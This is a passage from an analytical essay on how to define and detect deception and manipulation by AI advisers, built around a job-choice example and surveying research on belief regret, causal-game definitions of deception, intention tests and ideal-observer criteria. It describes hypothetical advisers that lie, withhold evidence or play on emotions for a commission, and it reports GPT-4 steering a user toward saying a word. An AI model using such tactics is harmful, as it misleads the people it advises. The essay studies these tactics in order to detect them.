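The researchers also leave open a hard case, in which a message makes Luca's beliefs slightly worse overall but improves the ones that matter to his decision. Belief regret and task regret give conflicting results in this case, and the researchers say more work is needed to find out what real people would call deceptive.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai and colleagues had language models play both speaker and listener in four tasks: a house sale, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and bargaining over a set of items. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations. Belief misalignment, which compares the listener's errors before and after the conversation, had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings. The correlation was 0.672 for a count of statements that a language model judged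 deceptive and 0.609 for a count of false statements.

A measure called "deceptive regret" reached a correlation of 0.738. It measures how much the listener's beliefs change, whether or not they become more accurate, so it isn't regret in the earlier sense. In one of the paper's examples, a seller answers every question honestly and corrects both of the buyer's mistakes. The conversation gets a good score for belief misalignment, −0.67, but its "deceptive regret" is 2 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 2.5. The high correlation may therefore depend on which conversations people saw.

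The researchers then trained a small Llama model to keep belief misalignment low in the house sale. It scored 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. Its task reward was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though the researchers don't consider this a significant sacrifice. Telling models to be truthful was less reliable, and one larger Llama model given that instruction had a belief misalignment score of 0.75.

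These scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The raw scores for the house sale generally range from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear, a conversation that left the buyer as well informed as before would score about 0.67. On that assumption, even the standard model's buyers ended up better informed on average, and the training improved on this.

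Measuring beliefs is also difficult, as the paper's charity example shows. A charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen and never mentions that the charity has yet to help 100 children. The count of deceptive statements is 0, but belief misalignment is 0.25. The researchers attribute the misalignment to the omission, which they say led the donor to believe that the charity had already helped 100 children, but in their own record the donor believed that from the start. The score rose because the donor had supposedly come to think that the charity had high costs and was not planning a kitchen, even though the worker described the kitchen throughout. A language model estimated the donor's beliefs, and at least the estimate about the kitchen looks like a mistake.

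The worker didn't correct the donor's mistaken belief, but a measure that uses the listener's prior beliefs as its baseline can't count that against the worker, because the donor already had the belief before the conversation.

### What to compare the message with

Suppose again that an old advertisement has convinced Mara that A pays 4. The adviser knows better but says nothing, and she takes B. Abdulhai and colleagues compare her with someone who never dealt with the adviser, so by their measure her regret is zero. Sobel compares the message she got with others the adviser could have sent. A message is deceptive, roughly, if another one would have brought her beliefs closer to the truth, and damaging if another one would have led her to a better decision. The adviser's silence is both, since a correction would have gained her 1.3.

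Sobel sees two faults in using the listener's prior beliefs as the baseline. A message can count as deceptive even if it had no influence on the listener, and the speaker may be unable to avoid deceiving her. For example, a listener might be so suspicious that she draws the same wrong conclusion from anything the speaker does, including staying silent. Her beliefs always end up worse than her prior, so a prior baseline would make every message deceptive. Under Sobel's definition none of them is deceptive, because no other message would have left her with better beliefs.

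*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper about agents that model each other's reasoning, uses a third comparison, defining regret as how much worse the victim's choice is than that of an agent that reasons two levels deeper and can detect the bluff. After the lie about job A, such an agent would keep A and be 1.3 better off than Mara. In the selected-truth case, Mara already recognizes that the facts were selected, so the comparison shows no loss.

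Sobel's definition of deception also allows exact results about harm. A message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent a message n such that

belief after m = p × (belief after n) + (1 − p) × ρ,

where p is less than 1, ρ is some belief that gives the truth no probability at all, and the belief after n gives it at least some. Deception in this sense can help the listener. Suppose A really pays 8. After one message, Mara gives a probability of 0.4 to a salary of 8 and 0.6 to a salary of 4. She scores A at 4.52 and wrongly takes B. After another message, which hints that A pays 10, she gives 0.5 to 10, 0.2 to 8 and 0.3 to 4. The second message is deceptive, because it halves the probability of the truth and moves the rest to something false. But she now scores A at 6.06 and takes it, which is the right choice.

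A message is strongly deceptive if some other message would have moved the listener's beliefs straight towards the truth:

belief after n = p × (belief after m) + (1 − p) × (certainty of the truth).

Sobel proves that a strongly deceptive message m must damage the listener, whatever she values, if none of her best choices after m is also a best choice after n. The belief she would hold after n differs from her belief after m only by putting more weight on the true state. If that extra weight makes her prefer a new option, the new option must be better in the true state. Conversely, a message that would damage the listener whatever she valued must be strongly deceptive. Lying therefore always damages a listener who takes every statement at face value, if every lie is strongly deceptive and changes her choice.

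The theorem explains what went wrong in the bandit. Results from arm 2 settle the gambler's question about that arm but leave her error about arm 1 in place, so they don't move her straight towards the truth. If the adviser could have told her both averages, which would have moved her all the way to the truth, then showing her only arm 2 is strongly deceptive and damaging.

Sobel generally counts revealing part of the truth as deceptive when the speaker could credibly reveal all of it. This rule classifies all three of our cases correctly if the state of the world includes what each former worker wrote. Mara's adviser lied in one case and withheld 14 testimonies in another, while the second user saw everything. If the state includes only how common regret is, the rule does not count withholding the testimonies as deceptive, because Mara has worked out the exact rate.

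Even with the fuller description, the rule tests whether something is missing, not which way the selection leans. Under the rule, an adviser that showed Mara three glad and three regretful testimonies to save her time would be as deceptive as one that showed her six regretful ones. Speakers nearly always have to leave something out, so a developer who enforced the rule would flag almost every useful summary.

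Consumer regulators avoid some of this by also looking at consequences. Sobel describes US Federal Trade Commission guidelines under which a practice, which can include leaving information out, is deceptive if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and has a material effect on her. He thinks his notion of damage captures these conditions better than his notion of deception. But whether Mara's adviser damaged her depends on what she values, and Sobel assumes that a message doesn't directly affect the receiver's payoff.

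### Scoring by old or new values

The selected testimonies violate that assumption. They cause the same problem for the regret formula, which uses one reward function to score Luca's choices with and without the message. We can score each woman's switch from A to B using her initial weight on pay, 0.7, or her final weight, which is 0.4 for Mara and 0.5 for the second user.

| Case | Regret by old values | Verdict | Regret by new values | Verdict | Right verdict |
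|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected truth | 1.3 | flag | −1.4 | permit | flag |
| False statement | 1.3 | flag | 1.3 | flag | flag |
| Balanced truth | 1.3 | flag | −0.5 | permit | permit |

Both versions detect the lie. Mara loses 1.3 by her old values when the selected testimonies lead her to take B, but the second user also loses 1.3 by hers after seeing all the evidence. Both women gain when the outcomes are measured by their new values.

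Judging a choice by someone's old values makes acting on any change in those values look like a mistake. A person who reads widely, comes to care less about money and takes a lower-paid job has chosen badly by the values she had before. Judging by new values makes persuasion look more beneficial the more thoroughly it changes someone's values. By their new values, the second user gains 0.5 units from switching and Mara gains 1.4. If the adviser had talked Mara out of caring about pay altogether, she would appear to gain 5 units. DR-MDP objectives that use a person's final values share this weakness.

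Averaging the two scores gives a worse result, because the selected truth then has a regret of −0.05 and the balanced truth 0.4. A developer would therefore permit the selected truth and flag the balanced one.

No other fixed weight distinguishes the two women either. If w is the weight on pay, the regret from taking B instead of A is 9w − 5. Both women made that switch, so using the same w for both gives them the same regret.

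If the testimonies had only helped Mara discover what she already valued, there could be a fact about which weight is correct. But if her weight really changed, there is no true value of w to compare the new one with, so a measure of accuracy can't determine which weight is correct.

Abdulhai and colleagues say that regret can handle white lies and misleading truths if the designer chooses the reward function carefully. In the selected-truth case, the verdict depends entirely on that choice. To flag Mara's adviser but permit the second user's adviser, a designer would have to use different weights for the two women, and the formula doesn't specify how to choose those weights.

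## Criteria based on the influencer's aim and method

Mara's adviser withheld the testimonies that would have left her in job A, whereas the second user's adviser withheld nothing. A criterion based on the adviser's aim and method can distinguish these cases directly. We can apply it without establishing whether Mara's beliefs or her values changed, so it could in principle count both the lie and the selected testimonies as manipulation.

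### Deception in causal games

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, restate the usual philosophical definition of deception in terms of behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram with arrows running from each agent's decision to the things it affects, including other agents' decisions and everyone's payoffs. Their definitions are:

- Belief: an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known it was false.
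- Intention: an agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting. Had the effect already been in place, it would have done something else.
- Deception: S deceives T about a proposition if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the proposition, the proposition is false and S does not believe it.

The false-statement case meets these conditions. Mara acts as though she knew that job A pays 4, and she would have taken A if she had known what it really pays. If the adviser would have said 4 whatever A paid, its behaviour doesn't respond to the truth, so it doesn't count as believing its own claim. And the adviser would have had no reason to lie if Mara were going to take B anyway.

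The definition excludes two kinds of mistake. If a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield but noise garbles the message, the submarine has not deceived anyone, because it didn't intend the error. A tennis umpire who makes a wrong call but believes it is right has not deceived anyone either.

Neither the selected testimonies nor the balanced ones leave anyone with a false belief, so neither counts as manipulation under the definition. This result is correct for the second user, but it is wrong for Mara because she was manipulated.

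Belief here depends on what someone does, not on how sure she is. Mara counts as believing the lie as soon as she finds it likely enough to switch to B. If the adviser says A pays 7, she takes A, as she would have done anyway. She therefore doesn't count as believing the lie, and the adviser hasn't deceived her.

The definition also seems to count some honest advisers as deceptive. When a false alarm from the honest check of A's finances leads Mara to choose B, she acts as though she knew a pay cut was coming. The adviser wanted her to take B, and it designed the check without knowing whether there would be a cut. Read literally, the definition classifies this as deception, although Mara knew how often the alarm was wrong. Ward and colleagues accept that treating belief as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale would.

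### What the adviser intends

Deception requires a false belief, but a criterion of manipulation could drop that condition and look at intention alone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

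The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. The agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it,

and no smaller set of outcomes passes the same test. The second condition keeps out side effects. The full definition also fixes each outcome only in particular circumstances, so that an agent doesn't count as intending something that would have happened regardless of what it did.

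Suppose the commission is worth 1 to Mara's adviser. The adviser gets 1 if it shows her the six regretful testimonies and 0 if it says nothing. But if her weight on pay were going to fall to 0.4 anyway, the adviser would also get 1 by saying nothing. It therefore intends the change in her values. By the same reasoning, the lying adviser intends her false belief about A's salary.

Intending to change someone isn't enough to identify manipulation, because an honest influencer can intend a change too. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that gets a reward of 1 whenever a user watches what it shows her. She watches anything that matches her taste or is addictive, so matching her taste and feeding her addictive content are equally good policies for the recommender. Ward and colleagues call feeding her addictive content manipulative and show that a recommender that does this intends her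 to watch. But a recommender that matches her taste also intends her to watch, since it would have no reason to match her taste if she were going to watch regardless.

The definition is more useful when applied to the evidence. If Mara's adviser had given her all 20 testimonies, she would have kept A and the adviser would have earned no commission. It would have earned the commission just the same if she had been certain to read only the regretful ones. So the adviser intended her not to read the glad ones, because they would have changed her choice.

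That suggests counting an influence as manipulative if the influencer intends the person to lack some piece of evidence because it would change her choice, though Ward and colleagues don't propose this criterion themselves. The lie meets it, since the adviser needed Mara not to know A's real salary. The selected testimonies also meet it, but the balanced ones don't. An adviser that left out testimonies only to save her time would not count as manipulative, because its reason had nothing to do with her choice. But the criterion is too broad in another way. A house buyer who keeps quiet about the highest price she would pay intends the seller not to know it because it would change the seller's choice, and few people would call that manipulation. The criterion would need to include something about what an adviser owes the person it advises.

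### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Intention is one of four features that definitions of manipulation draw on, according to Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The four are:

- Incentive: changing the person increases the reward that the system gets in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
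- Covertness: the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- Harm: on one account, she would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

The table applies these to the three cases, assuming that Mara's adviser acted for the commission and that the second user's adviser had none.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
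| Selected truth | yes | yes | partly | by her old values only |
| False statement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Balanced truth | no | no | no | by her old values only |

Covertness is hard to judge in the selected-truth case because a person can be aware of some aspects of an influence and not others. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques that covers cases where people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values and beliefs. Mara knows that the adviser picked the testimonies. She may not realise that stories about withered friendships work by making friendship salient, or that they have changed how much she cares about pay. Asking her might not settle this, because people tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether a system has changed them.

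Carroll and colleagues find problems with relying on any of the four criteria. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, and a system whose settings are still random could manipulate someone without any incentive to do so. A definition that leaves out intent would include a system that did something harmful once while trying actions at random. Defining manipulation by harm requires judging which changes are bad, and people will disagree about that. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid this disagreement, but it would count teaching as manipulation.

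Some writers think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. Many philosophers disagree.

### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to do something she has decided against and has failed to persuade her by reasoning. He might now exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgement or focus her attention on something she fears about her own plan. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, so an account of manipulation should either cover them or explain why it doesn't.

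One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Its clearest example is an imaginary subliminal advertisement that makes people buy Coke without thinking. But none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's deliberation so completely. Mara also deliberated in both of her cases, so neither the lie nor the testimonies would count as manipulation under this proposal.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a less demanding version. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The lie counts as manipulation because it works only as long as Mara doesn't recognise it. The balanced testimonies don't count, and the selected testimonies are again unclear, for the same reasons that covertness was hard to judge.

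Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are a problem for this view because they are easy to notice. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) describes a mother who responds to her daughter's minor decision by recalling how hard it was to raise her. The guilt trip works even though the daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing.

Carroll and colleagues reclassify such cases as coercion. Cohen replies that this would excuse far too much. Drug companies send charming sales representatives to doctors, who know why the representatives have come and still prescribe more of the companies' drugs. If open charm were coercion, those doctors would not be responsible for what they prescribed.

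Radim Bělohrad offers another defence, that the manipulator must at least hide his intentions. Cohen's counterexample is the open-label placebo, where a doctor tells a patient that the pill contains no drug. There is growing evidence that the pill still helps.

Mara's adviser could be just as open and tell her that it chose sad stories because it earns a commission on job B. She had already allowed for the selection, so the stories might still lower her weight on pay to 0.4. The disclosure would help her if it led her to ask for the other 14 testimonies. If she couldn't get them, she would know more about the adviser's motives but would be no better able to choose a job.

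### Leading someone astray

*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) describes Noggle's 1996 account, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant. Desires should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do. Emotions should draw attention to whatever matters most in the situation. To manipulate someone is to intentionally move one of these levers away from its ideal setting, or to keep it from getting there.

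This account fits Mara's two cases unusually well, because the lie moves a belief away from the truth and the sad stories make one consideration more salient than it should be. It doesn't require the influence to be hidden, so it also covers guilt trips.

Noggle's account needs a standard for the ideal settings. He doubts that emotions have objective standards, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He also rejects the standards of the person being influenced, because an influencer who didn't know them could never tell whether he was manipulating her. He therefore uses the influencer's own view of what is ideal for the other person. He compares this to lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes his own statement.

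If Mara's adviser thinks a fair reading of the evidence would leave her weight on pay at 0.6 but deliberately moves it to 0.4, the adviser has led her astray. An adviser that shows the second user everything has not led that user astray. The account therefore classifies all three cases correctly.

Noggle's test works only if the influencer has suitable ideals. Noggle accepts that a racist who sincerely thinks people ought to feel racial fear does not manipulate them by stirring it up. Werner finds this hard to accept. He imagines a school principal who uses a condescending tone to frighten a student from an oppressed group, because he thinks fear is the right state for her. He also imagines Egon, who believes other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. By Noggle's test, Egon can lie to people and play on their emotions without ever manipulating them for his own benefit.

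An AI adviser could easily resemble Egon. If its developer trained it only to earn commissions, the nearest thing it has to an ideal for Mara is that she should take job B. Or it may have no view about what is good for her, and then it has no ideal to lead her away from. The criterion could use the developer's ideals instead, but the developer may never have thought about how much weight Mara should put on pay.

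### Good reasons from an indifferent adviser

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) offers a way around this difficulty by treating indifference as the mark of manipulation. On this view, a manipulator wants a certain result and doesn't care whether the other person has good reasons for it. The view doesn't require the influencer to have ideals, so it can apply to an AI system that has none. It covers both of Mara's cases if the adviser would have used any message that persuaded her to choose job B.

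The view based on indifference also allows for Moti Gorin's point, which Cohen (2017) cites in *Manipulation and Deception*, that people can manipulate others with rational argument. Suppose that Mara is close to taking B for good reasons and hesitates only because she wonders whether its pension is safe. The adviser uses the accounts to prove to her that it is. The adviser's only motive is the commission, and it would have invented the accounts if it had needed to. Mara now has a good reason to take B and acts on it. This does not count as manipulation if manipulation always damages a person's reasoning, but it does on the view based on indifference.

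The objection may seem too strong, since it would apply to any salesperson who tells the truth because the truth happens to sell. The disagreement is about whether manipulation is a fault in the influencer's attitude or in its effect on the person. Mara has reason to care about the attitude, because an adviser that would have forged the accounts will probably mislead her another time. But the objection is of little use to a developer deciding which messages to block, because it applies equally to identical messages from an honest adviser and a cynical one.

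### Whether a lie is a form of manipulation

So far, a criterion has counted as good only if it flags both of Mara's cases. That requirement is easiest to defend if deception is a kind of manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues believe. Others, including Bělohrad, hold that all manipulation is deception, while Cohen argues that the two only partly overlap.

He distinguishes deception, which gives judgement false information, from manipulation, which interferes with how judgement works, for example by drawing attention away from some considerations or fixing it on others. One of his examples is a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers wrongly come to think the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, but the company has made no false claim, because a colour is neither true nor false. In another example, a shop offers a discount for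 cash while its neighbour adds a surcharge for cards. The terms are the same, but most people think the first shop is cheaper.

The people in these examples end up with a false belief, but Mara doesn't in the selected-truth case. The mechanism still fits her, because the stories fixed her attention on one kind of regret. By Cohen's distinction, the adviser manipulated her in that case and deceived her in the other.

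He also thinks the distinction matters morally. The duty not to tell people falsehoods is negative, whereas a duty to make sure their judgement works properly would be positive, and positive duties are usually weaker. Much everyday manipulation, such as waiting for the right moment to ask for something, is innocent. He allows that some relationships can strengthen a positive duty, and advising someone is plausibly one of them. Carson holds that even withholding information can deceive if there is a clear expectation or a professional obligation to provide it. Mara was entitled to expect the other testimonies, but she was not deceived about them, because she had worked out that they existed and what they must contain.

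If Cohen is right, a developer might reasonably use one test for false statements and another for interference with judgement, even though neither covers both cases. The second test would still have to distinguish Mara from the second user.

### Three other advisers

Mara's adviser both earned a commission and selected the evidence, so her case can't show which of the two an account's verdict depends on. Three variations of the case separate these factors.

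- The paid adviser earns a commission on job B but shows the second user every testimony, because it expects her to take B once she has read them all.
- The kindly adviser earns nothing. It thinks Mara would be happier working less, so it shows her only the regretful testimonies.
- The engagement-trained adviser has no stake in her choice. It shows her the six saddest testimonies because its developer rewarded it for keeping people reading.

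The paid adviser gives the second user the same evidence an unpaid one would. Each of the other two advisers gives Mara only regretful testimonies, and she takes job B. If the verdict should depend on what the user was given, a criterion should permit the paid adviser and flag the other two.

| Account | Paid, balanced | Kindly, selective | Engagement-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in causal games | permit | permit | permit |
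| Hidden influence | permit | depends on what Mara notices | depends on what Mara notices |
| Leading astray, by the influencer's ideals | permit | permit | no clear verdict |
| Indifference to reasons | flag | permit | flag |
| Intending her to lack evidence that would change her choice | permit | flag | permit |

No account in the table clearly classifies all three cases correctly. The indifference account reverses the correct verdicts on the first two. Under it, the paid adviser counts as manipulative because it would have used any method that worked, while the kindly adviser does not because it cares about Mara's reasons and thinks they favour B. A stricter version could count the kindly adviser as manipulative too, because it chose the stories for their effect and not to show her those reasons.

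Every adviser has to leave things out, but the kindly adviser may still do wrong by choosing what to leave out in order to get a particular decision. *The Ethics of Manipulation* makes a similar point about nudges, which are subtle changes to how people encounter a choice. Passengers on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

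Even if the kindly adviser is manipulative, it may not have acted wrongly overall. Several writers on nudges think a manipulative nudge can be justified if it helps the person enough. Whether a nudge is justified is a separate question from whether it is manipulative, and Noggle's account conflates the two by making manipulation depend on whether the adviser thinks the result is good.

### Systems without a clear intention

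The engagement-trained adviser is the most realistic of the three and the hardest case for accounts based on intention. Ward and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require access to a system's internal workings. The tester guarantees an outcome, and if the system then changes its behaviour, that is evidence that it intended the outcome.

They apply the test to an agent that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and continued to the end, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places went for the coin. They also told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana.

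A tester could try this on Mara's advisers by telling each one that she has already decided on job B. If the commissioned adviser stops showing sad stories, it was probably using them to get that decision. The engagement-trained adviser would presumably carry on, since the stories still hold her attention. For that adviser, Mara's choice of job and the lower weight she came to give pay were side effects, much as the destroyed car was for Bob.

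The test can find intention where there is none or miss it where it exists. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition of intention if the system acts optimally however its circumstances change, and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains from the departure. A commissioned adviser that doesn't meet the second condition might keep showing sad stories after Mara had decided, simply because it lost nothing by doing so, and the test would then miss its intention.

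The test can also indicate an intention that isn't there. When a user asked, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but it refused when he added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive. Naming it may instead have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Similarly, an adviser that learns its commission is safe may behave better only because the message drew its attention to the commission. Carroll and colleagues add that a system may not represent a person's beliefs and preferences as separate things, so its planning might not look like an attempt to influence her mind even if it has that effect.

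Lawmakers have tried to avoid the problem by covering effects as well as aims. The European Parliament's June 2023 amendments to the AI Act, which preceded the final law, covered techniques "with the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour. Under that wording, a regulator could act against the engagement-trained adviser without proving its aim, although the text also described the techniques as "purposefully" manipulative and required significant harm. Franklin and colleagues wanted the ban to mention preferences as well as behaviour, because a system might change what someone likes long before that affects her behaviour.

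There is also a formal definition that does without beliefs and intentions. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an incentive for S to deceive T about some fact V. Assuming that each agent is doing the best it can given what the others do, the conditions are roughly these:

1. T would have decided differently if S had followed some policy that was worse for S.
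2. S would have no such influence if T could observe V.
3. T's actual decision differs from the one she would make if she could observe V.

The definition doesn't mention aims, so it includes deception by omission and deception that is a side effect of pursuing something else. The lie about job A meets the definition because, if Mara could look up the salary, she would take A whatever the adviser said.

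For the selected testimonies, let V be the full set of 20. The result depends on how the modeller represents the change in Mara's values. In these models, observing V changes what someone knows but not how her payoffs work. If the modeller assumes that sad stories act directly on Mara's values, she still ends up at 0.4 after seeing the glad ones, so the adviser keeps its influence and the second condition fails. If the modeller instead lets her values depend on everything she has read, she ends up at 0.6 and takes A, so the definition flags the selected testimonies, whether the adviser was commissioned, kindly or engagement-trained. It still permits the balanced testimonies, because nobody can have an incentive to deceive the second user about something she has already seen.

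With that change, the definition correctly classifies all three original cases and all three variations, though "deception" is an odd word for a case in which the woman has no false beliefs. The definition is also easy to evade. Suppose the adviser could offer Mara a bonus large enough to make her take B even after reading everything. The adviser would then have some influence over her whether or not she could observe V, so the second condition would fail. Under the definition, the adviser would have no incentive to deceive her, even if it withheld the bonus and showed her the six sad stories instead. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two kinds of influence without modelling beliefs explicitly.

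## Criteria based on what the person would accept with fuller information

Ward and colleagues' definition gave the right verdicts once Mara's values could depend on everything she had read. That suggests a simpler question that leaves out the adviser's incentives. Would Mara still take job B if she knew what the adviser hid from her or misstated?

### The informed-choice test

Suppose the adviser has a body of evidence E, which includes the real salaries and all 20 testimonies. Let θ_E be the values Mara would have after taking in all of it, and let a be the job she takes after dealing with the adviser. Her informed loss is

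R_θ_E(s, a_E) − R_θ_E(s, a),

where s is the true state of the world and a_E is the job she would choose with values θ_E and correct beliefs. The test flags the adviser if the loss is above zero. The formula looks like regret, but regret leaves the designer to choose between a person's old and new values. Here the designer uses the values she would have had if the adviser had been open with her, which may be neither. Those values can differ between Mara and the second user.

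The part about correct beliefs comes from Carroll and colleagues, who suggest that an AI's objective could score every outcome as the person would rate it if her beliefs were correct. This is enough to identify the lie as manipulation, but it misses the selected testimonies because Mara's beliefs about the jobs are already correct and, at a weight of 0.4, she rates B higher. Identifying those also requires asking how her values would have turned out with fuller information.

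The idea of consulting a better-informed judge is older. According to ideal observer theories in ethics, to call one thing better than another is to say how someone with ideal knowledge and temperament would react to them. Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951) gives this observer unlimited knowledge of the non-ethical facts and unlimited powers of perception. Richard Brandt's 1959 version is closer to a human being, one who is well informed, imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal.

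Neither observer could take Mara's place in the test, which has to allow Mara to prefer A and the second user to prefer B. An impartial observer with all the facts would give only one answer to whether A is better than B. Brandt's conditions might also conflict with one another, since someone may care less about pay after vividly imagining a withered friendship but not after reading about it calmly.

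In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He applied it to humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning can apply to one person. Yudkowsky's last condition goes beyond information. Reading all the testimonies would leave Mara's weight on money at 0.6. But if she wishes she cared less about money, the person she wishes she were might have a weight of 0.5 and take B.

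None of these writers proposes the informed-loss test. It combines Carroll and colleagues' correct beliefs with the philosophers' informed judge. In this test, the judge is the person herself, and her information is limited to what the adviser had.

### Running the test

| Case | Job taken | w after all the evidence | Score of A | Score of B | Informed loss | Verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
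| Selected truth | B | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 | flag | flag |
| False statement | B | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 | flag | flag |
| Balanced truth | B | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0 | permit | permit |

All three verdicts are right. The lie fails even if E contains only the salary that the adviser misstated. Mara's weight then stays at 0.7, and her loss is 1.3.

The test also classifies the three other advisers correctly. The paid adviser passes because the second user read everything before she chose. The kindly adviser and the engagement-trained adviser fail, whatever their motives, because both leave Mara in a job she would have turned down.

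A fair summary can also pass, even though the rule requiring the whole truth flagged it. If reading three glad and three regretful testimonies leaves Mara's weight above 5/9, she takes A, as she would have after reading all 20.

But the test considers only the person's final choice. Suppose the adviser falsely tells the second user, before she has read anything, that A pays 4. She takes B with her weight still at 0.7. The full evidence would have lowered her weight to 0.5 and led her to the same job, so her informed loss is zero and the lie passes the test. An adviser could therefore deceive anyone and still pass, provided it correctly guessed what that person would have chosen with the full evidence.

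One way to fix the test is to ask the informed person about the message as well as the job. After the second user has read everything and learned of the lie, she could say whether she accepts having been treated that way. Most people would probably object, and the test would then flag the lie. But the result would now depend on how much she minds, and someone delighted with her job might forgive almost any method.

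### The same evidence in a different order

The verdict changes at w = 5/9, and Mara's informed weight of 0.6 is only about 0.04 above that, so a small difference in how she takes in the evidence could reverse the verdict.

Suppose that the regretful testimonies lower her weight by 0.3 whenever she reads them, and that the glad ones close a third of the gap between her weight and 1. If she reads the regretful ones first, her weight goes from 0.7 to 0.4 and then up to 0.6, and she takes A. If she reads the glad ones first, it goes from 0.7 to 0.8 and then down to 0.5, and she takes B. In both cases she has read the same 20 testimonies and believes the same things about them. Judged by the first order, the adviser that showed her only the regretful ones led her into the wrong job, but judged by the second, she would have taken the same job after reading all 20.

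The developer could combine the two orders. The average of the two informed weights is 0.55, at which B is worth 5.35 and A 5.30, so averaging permits the selected testimonies by a margin of 0.05. Flagging an adviser if any order favours the other job would protect Mara, but it might also flag the second user's adviser, because some order of the same testimonies might have left her weight above 5/9. Flagging an adviser only if every order favours the other job would not flag Mara's.

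It is also unclear how long she should keep reading. Under the same invented rule, if she reads the testimonies a second time, again with the regretful ones first, she goes from 0.6 to about 0.53 and switches to B.

There is some evidence that people are this sensitive, though it concerns the order of questions more than the order of evidence. Kanwal and Tran cite survey research in which the wording and order of questions changed people's answers, and experiments in which preferences depended on whether researchers asked people to choose, rate or price the options. They conclude that measuring a preference also helps form it. If so, even a fully informed Mara might not have one weight to report. Asking her to put a price on a free evening could produce a different weight from asking her to pick a job.

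A defender of the test can reply that people notice such effects and correct for them. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* discusses a system that works out values roughly as people do, checking its reasoning for mistakes by its current standards. If it starts close enough to where people are, it may remove errors faster than it introduces them. According to the post, it is also harder to be wrong about general principles of thinking than about a specific question of value. Mara may be unsure how much pay matters and still be certain that the answer shouldn't depend on which story she read last. She could read the testimonies in several orders and look for a weight for pay that stays the same.

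That would help if the orders converge for her, but they may not. "Close enough" is also hard to interpret if there may be no right weight to be close to.

The other reply is to give no verdict when the orders disagree. The test could still give a verdict on the lie, since correcting the salary alone produces a loss of 1.3 without any testimonies. But it would give none on the selected-truth case if Mara responds to order in the way just described. People who are nearly undecided are also the ones an adviser can most easily sway, so the test would give no verdict where a developer most needs one.

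### Whether anyone can be fully informed

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach the states of mind that ideal observer theories call for. They argue that inferring a person's ideal preferences from her biased feedback instead would require a model of human bias that nobody knows how to write. Critics of ideal observer theories similarly object that anyone can try to be impartial, but it is hard to imagine being omniscient, and harder still to know how one would then feel about anything.

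The informed-loss test requires much less. E contains two salaries and 20 testimonies, all of which the adviser already has. Someone must still predict how 14 more testimonies would affect Mara's weight, and because the margin is 0.04, the prediction must be very accurate.

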